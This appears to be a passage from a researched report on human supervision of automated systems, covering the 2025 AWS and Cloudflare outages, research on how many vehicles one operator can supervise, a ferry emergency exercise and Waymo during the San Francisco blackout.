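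US rules on control rooms were already changing when the pipe broke. After the 2005 study, Congress told the regulator, PHMSA, to act, and in 2009 the agency issued a control-room management rule. The rule requires companies to limit operators' fatigue, review their alarms and follow a standard for screen displays, but they had until August 2011 to comply. PHMSA did not require control-room staff to train as a team until 2017.

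Operators can limit a spill with valves that close automatically or by remote control, as GAO, the US government's audit office, noted in testimony. In 2022 PHMSA required such valves, or an equivalent, on many new and replaced pipelines, and gave companies 30 minutes to close them after identifying a rupture. That deadline would not have helped at Marshall, because it starts only when a rupture is identified, and the Edmonton control room began closing valves within a minute of the phone call. The 2022 rule also requires companies to define which unexplained changes in pressure or flow may indicate a rupture, and to have procedures for identifying one promptly. Enbridge had a similar list in 2010, but its staff thought they could explain the changes they saw.

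## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: recovery without a procedure

Engineers at Amazon noticed their fault almost immediately and located it within an hour, whereas the Enbridge control room took 17 hours to recognise its fault. Even so, Amazon's recovery took most of a day. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and databases to other organisations over the internet. Late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, and many AWS services that rely on it failed too. The outage disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025).

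The operators in this case are engineers who supervise automated services through alarms, logs and typed commands. They seldom face a failure this large. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.95 per cent over the previous five years. That implies about 22 hours of downtime, roughly two-thirds of it from this outage.

### How the automation emptied an address record

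The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory that translates names, such as the one for DynamoDB in Virginia, into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach each other on the internet. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which are machines that distribute incoming requests. Their addresses and capacities change constantly, so AWS automated the upkeep of the directory.

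AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. The Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing the addresses to use and each one's share of traffic. The Enactor enters the latest plan in the directory. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails. To change a name's entry, an Enactor must first obtain a lock, which keeps the other two from changing that entry at the same time.

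Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, added details in a conference talk that December, and Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began updating DynamoDB's various names. It then failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt.
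2. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing new plans, and a second Enactor applied one of the newest to every name.
3. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans many versions older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor got the lock for DynamoDB's main name and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
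5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, and every address under the main name disappeared with it.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the order in which independent processes finish. Anyone who looked up the name now got a valid reply with no addresses.

The Enactors should have repaired the entry moments later by applying the next plan. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could return to that plan if the new one was bad. The directory accepted either both changes or neither. Since the current plan no longer existed, the Enactors could not create the pointer, so every further update failed and an engineer had to intervene.

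As Surfing Complexity (2025) points out, AWS had added the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the pointer to make the system more reliable. Howard's team later built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design did not allow this race. Small changes over the years had introduced it, so no review of the original design could have found it.

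### Fifty minutes to find the fault

| Pacific time | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty and connections fail | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's address records | 50 min |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key tools | 1 h 27 min |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the address records | 2 h 37 min |
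| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit requests to the server-management system and start restarting it | 4 h 26 min |
| 5:28 a.m. | The server-management system recovers | 5 h 40 min |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers connect to the network normally again | 10 h 48 min |
| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual-server service recovers fully | 14 h 2 min |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's stated end of the event | 14 h 32 min |

The outage was easy to detect because connections failed everywhere at once. The team responsible for the address system received hundreds of alarms, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Howard said that teams often respond to an incident by adding another alarm, and he urged engineers to consider how they would sort through all their alarms in a very large failure. The plans also had long random identifiers, which tired people struggled to work with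 in the middle of the night.

The engineers had practised for the address system being unable to make progress. However, many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. They could have restored the records without these tools but judged it faster to repair some of the tools first. After locating the fault, they took 107 minutes to restore the records, about twice as long as they had taken to locate the fault.

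The engineers did all this without knowing exactly how the race had happened. They knew that it could occur in any region, so they had switched off the address automation worldwide by 5:38 a.m. The existing addresses stayed in place, and AWS had enough spare capacity to run without the automation for a while. The team had a tested fix by 22 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. Recovery required only a partial diagnosis because the engineers could hold the system in a safe state while they worked out the rest.

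### The backlog that would not clear

More than four-fifths of the outage came after the engineers restored the address records. AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on its physical machines. A management system keeps a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers already running kept working, but the management system could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

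When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse", in which the system stayed busy but recovered no more leases.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager handles 100 requests a second. A request expires after 60 seconds, and the machine then sends a new one, but the expired request stays in the queue. If 12,000 machines request a lease at once, 6,000 get one in the first minute. The other 6,000 requests expire, and 6,000 new ones join the queue behind them. The manager processes the expired requests during the second minute, and by the end of it the new ones have expired too. This cycle repeats, so the manager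 never grants another lease unless someone intervenes. If an engineer empties the queue and the 6,000 machines send new requests, the manager can grant all the remaining leases in a minute.

With 9,000 machines, the same manager would recover without help. It would spend half a minute on 3,000 expired requests and still have enough time to serve the 3,000 new ones. A somewhat larger backlog can therefore turn a two-minute delay into a permanent stoppage. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, one that continues after its original cause has gone. In *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), a University of New Hampshire expert says that cloud services cannot simply be switched back on, because the returning demand would overwhelm them. Human staff can face a similar surge when many machines request help at once.

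AWS stated that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". The engineers tried several remedies, working carefully to avoid making matters worse. At 4:14 a.m., 109 minutes after the collapse began, they limited incoming work and started restarting parts of the management system, which emptied its queues. The leases were back 74 minutes later, so finding the right remedy took longer than carrying it out.

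The recovery then caused further trouble. New virtual servers need network settings before they can communicate, and hours of delayed settings had piled up. At about 5:30 a.m., automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers began to fail because some newly started servers did not yet have their settings. The checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., more than 80 minutes after customers' connection errors had begun. AWS took much longer to recognize this fault than the original one, perhaps because it affected only some load balancers and began during another emergency.

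At 9:36 a.m. engineers stopped the health checks from removing equipment automatically, which ended the connection errors. As with the address system, the fix included switching off automation that was acting on bad information. Some customers' data-analysis systems remained unavailable after AWS's stated end of the event, until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

### Did the loss of experienced staff prolong the outage?

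The day after the outage began, jmason.ie's *Today is when Amazon brain drain finally caught up with AWS* (2025) quoted a column in *The Register* by Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS. Quinn wrote that AWS had taken 75 minutes to narrow the problem to one service, which he called a "patently absurd length of time". He suspected that too many experienced engineers had left. He argued that a company can hire people who understand DNS, but not someone who remembers which seemingly unrelated system contributed to earlier outages.

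In *AWS Outage That Took Down Internet*, Landymore linked the failure to job cuts in July 2025, when AWS eliminated at least hundreds of positions. He acknowledged that it was unclear which roles AWS had cut.

Quinn's figure comes from AWS's public updates, so it measures how quickly AWS informed the public rather than how quickly its engineers found the fault. Robinson (2025), in *Major AWS outage across US-East region breaks half the internet*, reported a first notice at 12:11 a.m. and a later one at 1:26 a.m., 75 minutes apart. But AWS later said that its engineers had located the fault by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure began and 48 minutes before the later notice. Fifty minutes may still be too long for a company with AWS's resources.

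Howard gives other reasons for the delay: too many alarms, awkward identifiers and tools that depended on the broken component. An experienced engineer might have picked out the important alarm sooner, but no one could have remembered this race, because the team had never considered that such an old plan might become active. Howard had been at Amazon for 20 years, six of them on DynamoDB, so the team had not lost all its veterans. He is, however, an Amazon employee explaining an embarrassing failure, and his talk did not address staff departures.

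Experience may have mattered more after 2:25 a.m., when engineers had to restore an overloaded system without a procedure. Someone who had dealt with a similar collapse might have thought of limiting requests and emptying the queues well before 4:14. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that spread to dependent services, but experience of an earlier outage helps only if the engineers who have it are still there or have passed on what they learned.

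A faster diagnosis could have saved more than 50 minutes. Leases kept expiring until 2:24 a.m., so an earlier repair would have left a smaller backlog. In the invented example, having a quarter fewer machines waiting was enough for the system to recover automatically instead of collapsing. If AWS was similarly close to its limit, a small delay in diagnosis could have delayed recovery by many hours. AWS has not said how many leases had expired or how many its system could have renewed without help.

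The published evidence therefore establishes when the engineers found the fault and shows that several things other than inexperience slowed them down. Determining whether a team with more veterans would have been faster would also require records of who responded, how long they had worked on these systems, and how quickly AWS had diagnosed comparable failures before the departures.

Later reports don't resolve the matter. In the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several Amazon engineers said job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that job cuts increased outages, and it told Fortune (2026) that AWS had no part in a run of failures on its shopping site. Quinn later wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, published in his newsletter Last Week in AWS, that he did not consider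 Amazon's outages unusually frequent or severe.

### Cloudflare's suspected attack

On 18 November 2025, four weeks after the AWS outage, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack, had its worst outage since 2019. Its engineers had more trouble with diagnosis than with recovery. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

A change to database permissions caused the outage. Cloudflare uses machine learning to judge whether a visitor to a website is a person or a program. Every five minutes, a database query produces a file listing the characteristics the model uses. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 characteristics to more than 200. The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 and crashed when it loaded the file.

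Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network repeatedly failed and recovered. An internal fault would not normally behave like this, so the team suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page then went down too, although it ran on another company's equipment, and some engineers concluded that an attacker might be targeting both. Several very large attacks had occurred in the preceding weeks, and engineers discussed in their chat room whether this was another.

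The suspicion was reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that the status page fails by chance one time in a thousand and that an attacker would bring it down one time in ten. Its failure then multiplies the odds of an attack, relative to an internal fault, by 100. Cloudflare later called the page's failure a coincidence. The calculation assumes that an internal fault could not bring the page down. A major outage can send crowds of visitors to a status page, and if they can overload it, its failure is much weaker evidence of an attack.

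Like the Enbridge staff, the Cloudflare engineers began with a familiar explanation. Theirs was alarming, so they didn't treat the situation as harmless, but it may have directed their early efforts at the wrong problem. Between 11:32 and 13:05 UTC they investigated high traffic and errors in a storage service and tried measures such as redirecting traffic and limiting accounts.

In its account, Cloudflare does not identify a single observation that ruled out an attack. One misleading sign disappeared when every part of the database began producing the bad file and the failure became constant. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped distributing it at 14:24 and had a good version in place worldwide by 14:30. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, also saw errors from servers failing to process requests, but no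 sign of trouble in the network connections.

| Time since customers first saw errors | AWS | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identified the source | 50 min | 2 h 9 min |
| They repaired the original fault | 2 h 37 min | 3 h 2 min |
| All main services recovered | 14 h 32 min | 5 h 38 min |

Cloudflare spent most of the time before its repair diagnosing the problem. Its engineers could then replace the bad file with an old one. A backlog of login attempts slowed the customer dashboard for most of an hour, but the network did not collapse again. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another configuration change caused a second outage, which Cloudflare ended in about 25 minutes. The shorter time might reflect better preparation, but engineers can also more easily suspect a change they have just made on purpose.

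### Rehearsed failures

Many computing companies deliberately cause failures to prepare for real ones. Netflix popularised the method in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off live servers at random during working hours. Engineers usually predict how the system should respond, then break one part, watch the effects, and stop if customers begin to have problems. On practice days, staff also respond to a staged emergency, and may not know in advance what has failed.

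These exercises test whether the automation recovers by itself, which may reveal hidden faults, and give staff experience of failures that rarely occur naturally. For the staff, a practice day is much like refresher training, except that they use the real tools and may work on the real system.

The AWS outage shows that a rehearsal can miss a critical dependency. An exercise that broke the Enactor itself would probably have revealed that the team's recovery tools depended on it. Akamai, an AWS competitor, says AWS's customers had a similar problem because their written recovery procedures assumed that they could still send commands to AWS. A useful rule for planning exercises is therefore to disable the recovery tools as well as the service.

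Scale is harder to reproduce. In the example above, a rehearsal with 9,000 machines would have succeeded without revealing that 12,000 would halt the manager. Shutting down a whole region for practice would cause the harm the company wants to avoid. AWS is adding tests of the server-management system's recovery to its existing large-scale tests, and will limit incoming work based on the queue's length. If the limit works, the system should avoid a collapse without an engineer having to recognise the problem.

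Another way to rehearse is to use the emergency system every day. Howard described a choice between separate routes for urgent and routine address changes and a single route for both. Engineers know that a single route works because it is in constant use. But constant use also gives a hidden flaw more chances to appear. Routine changes produced most of the plans that piled up before the outage, and Howard said the race would never have occurred with fewer plans.

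The argument that rehearsals shorten recovery is stronger than the evidence for it. Gremlin's *Reliability lessons from the 2025 AWS DynamoDB outage* argues that large outages are bound to happen eventually, but Gremlin sells tools for failure testing. A single outage also cannot show how a better-rehearsed team would have done. Comparing companies that rehearse with companies that don't would be misleading, because those that rehearse probably have better engineers and tools.

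A fairer test would randomly assign some teams to rehearse and compare their recovery times with the other teams' times. It would need many incidents because recovery times vary widely. Suppose a recovery that is one standard deviation slower than typical takes 2.7 times as long. Researchers would then need about 125 incidents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction in the typical time. A large company could collect enough small incidents for this, but not enough regional outages.

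The Dutch experiment on unpredictable practice for pilots provides some indirect support. If its results hold for engineers, varied practice days should improve skills that many outages require, such as sorting alarms, limiting demand and freezing automation. The practice would help a team less in finding a race condition that nobody has imagined.

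## Experiments on how many vehicles one person can supervise

The engineers at AWS and Cloudflare looked after thousands of machines, but one repair could help all of them. Someone who supervises drones, ships or cars usually has to help each vehicle separately. A company needs fewer staff if each person can supervise more vehicles, and researchers have been trying for about twenty years to find out how many one person can handle.

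### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can serve. The measure comes from research on ground robots and depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can operate without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a vehicle can run unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator spends a minute on each vehicle in turn and gets back to the first just as its 9 minutes run out.

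This schedule has no slack. Suppose the tenth vehicle has an emergency that takes the operator 20 minutes instead of 1. The first vehicle needs attention one minute into the emergency and the second a minute after that, so by the ninth minute all nine are waiting. When the emergency is over, the operator works through them in order and gets to each one 19 minutes late.

Giving the operator fewer vehicles reduces the number that wait but does much less to shorten the wait. Even with only two vehicles, the second would wait at least 11 minutes, because it can manage alone for no more than 9 of the 20 minutes. To protect that vehicle, the company needs another operator or a vehicle that can stop safely by itself.

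A fan-out of ten also means that the operator is busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, that threshold would limit the operator to seven vehicles.

Spare time lets operators help each other. If ten operators have seven vehicles each and an emergency with one vehicle occupies its operator, the other nine can share that operator's six remaining vehicles and will be busy about 77 per cent of the time. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA paper, describes teams of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. The pilots must keep switching between aircraft and tasks, and anyone who takes over a colleague's vehicle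 must first find out what it is doing.

### Waiting, and not noticing

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the basic formula is too optimistic because it assumes that help arrives at once. They added waiting time (WT):

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise it needs help. This second wait is a recognition lag. If vehicles in the example wait half a minute in the queue and a minute and a half unnoticed, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

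An operator who turns to a vehicle also needs time to work out what it was doing and what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when people selected a vehicle, not when they understood its problem. If this time adds another half minute to the interaction, fan-out falls to about 3.6, so the operator can properly serve only three vehicles.

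The test of the corrected formula had 12 participants, mostly officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones followed planned missions, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. One half-hour session had seven such events and the other had 13. Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation. The lowest gave them a table of times, while the highest armed and fired weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

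Most of the delay came from waits for operators to notice a problem, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a vehicle and 35 seconds in the queue. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their estimate of how many drones a person could supervise in the harder session fell by 36 per cent at the highest level of automation, which left operators the least to do, and by up to 67 per cent at other levels.

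Extra unexpected events lengthened the queue and the time vehicles waited unnoticed, but did not significantly increase the time operators spent on each vehicle. An employer who measured only interaction time would have missed most of the problem. Some participants had software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. This help backfired because they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate attention.

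Only three people used each level of automation, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The number of drones was always four, so the capacity estimates come from the formula and weren't tested with larger or smaller fleets. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, although some operators may have noticed the problem and been thinking about it. They describe the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

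### Drones, ships and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a broader drone study, A26, by ASSURE, its university research alliance. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers, in which people supervised between two and twenty vehicles. None of the studies used real aircraft on missions like those companies are planning. Few researchers measured collisions or lost aircraft, and many relied on participants' own ratings of their workload. Most participants had no pilot's certificate.

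The project team then built computer models of one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones, or up to 11 drones setting controlled fires along a ridge. For the delivery work, they wrote 38 scenarios in which something unexpected happened. But in 2021 they dropped a planned simulation with human participants and expanded the modelling, so the predictions in A26 about what supervisors could do come from modelling, without observations of any supervisors.

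By the fan-out calculation, if one person supervises 100 drones and helping a drone takes one minute, each drone must fly for 99 minutes before it needs help again. With 20-minute deliveries, at most one flight in five could need help. If the supervisor should be busy only 70 per cent of the time, the limit is about one flight in seven. The delivery scenario assumed predictable weather and reliable communications. A storm or a network failure could invalidate either assumption for every drone in the area.

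Julie Adams, the first author of the ASSURE report, later led a study that did have human participants. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes the study, in which certified pilots supervised four large simulated aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. The pilots also had to answer radio instructions and keep clear of other aircraft at an airport without a control tower.

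In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues asked gamers and trained navigators to supervise one or three simulated vessels and step in twice. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell had people at Coventry University watch videos from a small fleet of automated cars and call a remote driver when a car was stuck.

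| Study | Participants | Vehicles per person | Routine work | Unexpected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon State University | Certified pilots | 4 aircraft | Pilots managed it successfully | Worse when other aircraft intruded, especially two at once |
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | 1 or 3 ships | Length of monitoring affected boredom | Worse with three ships, less time or no decision aid |
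| Bogg and Birrell | 24 people | 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars | People mostly did what the car's message indicated | More interventions when an expected alert did not appear |

The Oregon State result fits the corrected formula. The two intruding aircraft came from distant places, so the pilot had to deal with one while the other kept approaching. The university's account gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how badly performance suffered. But it shows that a ratio of aircraft to pilots that is comfortable for most of a flight can be too high for a few minutes.

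Veitch and colleagues gave participants either 20 or 60 seconds to prevent an accident. Cummings and Mitchell's participants took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone after selecting it. The tasks differ, but a ship's supervisor who took that long would run out of time even if no other ship were waiting. Ships generally move slowly, which gives operators longer to decide, but their inertia means operators must also act earlier.

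In Veitch's experiment, an automatic warning came before the first intervention, but participants had to notice the second danger themselves. They had just dealt with one critical event and probably expected another. Gamers and navigators performed about equally well, so navigation experience gave no clear benefit in these scenarios.

### When to step in

Bogg and Birrell's experiment tested a display that showed how long each car had been stationary and why. The border of a car's video turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers left out this alert for the last stop in each 15-minute trial. Without it, participants called for help more often, both for stuck cars and for those that only needed time, although the researchers had expected them to miss more stuck cars.

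Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates pressure to act, and that the amber border reassured people that the car had detected the delay. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not see. However, the stop without an alert was always the car's last stop, so fatigue or earlier experience in the trial may have contributed.

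The car's text message had a stronger effect than the border. Participants called a driver 92 per cent of the time when the message requested help, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. This is efficient if the messages are right, but a person who nearly always follows them adds little protection when a car is in trouble and reports no problem.

The ratio of one person to nine cars also leaves out the remote drivers. In the experiment, each car had an event that might need help about once every ten minutes, so nine cars would produce about 13 or 14 events in a 15-minute trial. If each event took a remote driver five minutes to resolve, the fleet would need four or five drivers as well as the monitor. Events on real roads should be much rarer, but any published ratio still depends on whether the company counts these drivers.

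Experience may affect how soon people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) at Australia's research agency CSIRO had 27 people each supervise one simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck, and participants could intervene once. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with intermediate or substantial experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

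If this holds for several vehicles, experienced operators would waste less attention on problems that solve themselves and could supervise more vehicles. But waiting is dangerous when the problem is real, as it was at Enbridge. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because only five participants counted as experienced and the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four.

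### One ferry with several emergencies

Interaction time is difficult to estimate for the emergencies that matter most. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, point out that an autonomous ship should at least be able to bring itself to a safe state. If it can't, the engineers have either overlooked the danger or misunderstood its consequences. Remote operators will therefore face rare emergencies that nobody designed their displays and controls to handle.

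An exercise in Stockholm gives some idea of how much attention one such emergency could take. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated emergencies on *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that crosses 700 metres of water and normally has one crew member on board. For the exercise, an operator controlled the ferry from its own bridge with the windows covered, using only cameras, a chart and other instruments. Three researchers played passengers, and three members of the Stockholm Fire Department served as rescuers.

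A dummy representing a passenger fell overboard. Then the battery compartment caught fire, and the remaining passengers had to leave. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, and it drifted towards an obstacle.

The operator supervised only one vessel but described "too many external links" at the busiest moments. He had to monitor the ferry and the radio while talking to rescue organisations and passengers. The cameras showed only part of the ferry's emergency station, and he wanted a view from above to judge the distance to the person in the water and to the rescue boats. The real firefighting system below deck had no remote control. He had to rely on a passenger to throw a lifebuoy and on the rescuers to pull anyone from the water.

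The operator and the rescuers communicated well at first, but difficulties arose when the firefighters had to do work that a crew would normally do or explain. The firefighters wanted clearer information about whether the ferry had power, who could control it and whether it might move. They were not sailors and did not know the vessel, and they doubted that everyone would be willing to operate an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions. The ferry's two ends look similar, which makes directions such as "bow" and "port" ambiguous. To board, the firefighters had to jump onto a ledge and open a gate.

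The rescuers also needed to know how many passengers were aboard, because a missing person might be in the water. An uncrewed ferry may have no passenger list and nobody to count them. Sending the rescuers more information would only partly help, because they are already busy with several conversations on the way to an emergency. Costa and colleagues suggest that a command centre filter the information for them.

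The fire department estimated that a boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if its crews were busy. A remote operator would have to stay with the ferry at least that long, so the 20-minute emergency in the fan-out example is not extreme. If the same person supervised other ferries, someone else would have to take them over. The operator proposed a shared centre that could answer passengers' general questions for many ferries. This would relieve him of part of the work, but he would still have to decide what the ferry should do.

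The exercise may have understated the difficulty. Everyone knew the scenarios beforehand, the weather was good, and there was little other traffic. The operator was also still on board, where he could presumably feel the ferry move. But he found the covered bridge much calmer than an ordinary safety drill and thought the calm helped him think clearly. He also warned that the distance could make an emergency feel like a video game. One exercise with one operator cannot show which effect would usually be stronger.

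### Too little to do

Most of these experiments kept people fairly busy, but a fleet of reliable vehicles may leave its operator idle for hours. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Cummings and colleagues had volunteers supervise four simulated drones in four-hour shifts. The drones needed human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and concentrated less well as the shift went on. Yet some did well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time, according to MIT News. Cummings concluded that operators need to pay enough attention at the right moments, rather than all the time.

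An MIT thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, found that people who paid more attention generally performed better, particularly at tracking targets. The best performers either concentrated intensely or returned their attention to the task at intervals. Busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with the automation's tracking. So giving bored operators more to do can encourage them to interfere with work the vehicles are doing well.

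In a follow-up, Cummings and colleagues tested sounds that prompted people to look back at the screen. Each participant worked two four-hour sessions, one with the alerts and one without. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2013) concluded that the alerts could help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. An employer could let operators choose whether to use the alerts, or switch them on only when someone has done nothing for a while.

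These results are encouraging for ordinary work, but even participants who gave input only once every half hour had eight chances in a shift to practise returning to the task. Occasional glances work well if the vehicles can wait for the next glance, but badly if the operator has only 20 seconds to respond. In Veitch's experiment, monitoring for 30 minutes instead of five had only minor effects on performance, but half an hour is too short to reproduce a dull shift.

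Assigning each operator more vehicles would reduce the boredom but make emergencies harder to manage. Suppose each vehicle can run alone for 99 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Four vehicles would keep the operator busy 4 per cent of the time, and 70 vehicles 70 per cent. During a 20-minute emergency with one vehicle, however, about 14 of the other 69 would need help, compared with fewer than one on average in the fleet of four. A company could avoid this trade-off by giving idle operators other work that they can drop at once, such as practising how to handle faults.

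### Rules for drones and ships

The US rule for small drones, section 107.35, forbids one person from operating several aircraft at once without a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version had been under White House review since July 2026, and the FAA had until 7 December 2026 to publish it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

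A Department of Transportation official said the final rule would be very close to the published proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. FedScoop's list of subjects the rule will cover includes operations, manufacturing, separation distances and record-keeping. It does not mention a maximum number of aircraft per person, but it is only a summary.

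The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. This could spare remote supervisors some of the encounters that troubled the pilots at Oregon State, but it would also make safety depend on crewed pilots seeing small drones in time.

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032. Under its principles, every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene when necessary, but one master may oversee several ships. A master dealing with a fire on one ship may not have time to intervene on another, even with the means to do so.

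Even a strict ratio of operators to vehicles guarantees little by itself. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues study a British military drone that was lost during a landing in June 2018 with five people in its control station, including two pilots and an instructor. Extra people help only if they have clear roles and the right information. Instead of fixing a ratio, a regulator could require the company to show that, while one emergency occupies an operator for 20 minutes, every other vehicle gets help in time or stops safely.

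## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: many robotaxis asking for help at once

Robotaxi companies run fleets with far fewer remote staff than cars. This works on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis had the same difficulty with the dark lights that day. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped abruptly at the lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and drivers had to swerve around them.

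### Answering questions instead of driving

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and the company says nobody drives them remotely. In an ambiguous situation, a car sends a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones, where the question might be which lane is closed. The agent can watch video from the car's cameras, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. In harder cases the agent can suggest a path, which the car's software then accepts or rejects.

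Agents don't watch particular cars. According to a letter from Waymo published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), an agent answers a car's request, which usually takes seconds, then returns to a shared pool and takes a request from another car. Because the cars ask for help, this should avoid the main delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, in which operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. But each car has to detect its own difficulty, and the agent starts without knowing what the car has been doing.

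Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A team of senior agents in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

At 30 seconds a question, 70 agents could answer 8,400 questions an hour. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week average about 2,400 an hour, so the agents could answer 3.5 questions for every ride. Outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity the cars normally use, because Waymo keeps the number of requests confidential. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

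### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. But a car sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

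Most of the times given below come from Waymo (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. The rest come from a San Francisco Chronicle article on the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit republished as *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark, and by Waymo's account its cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
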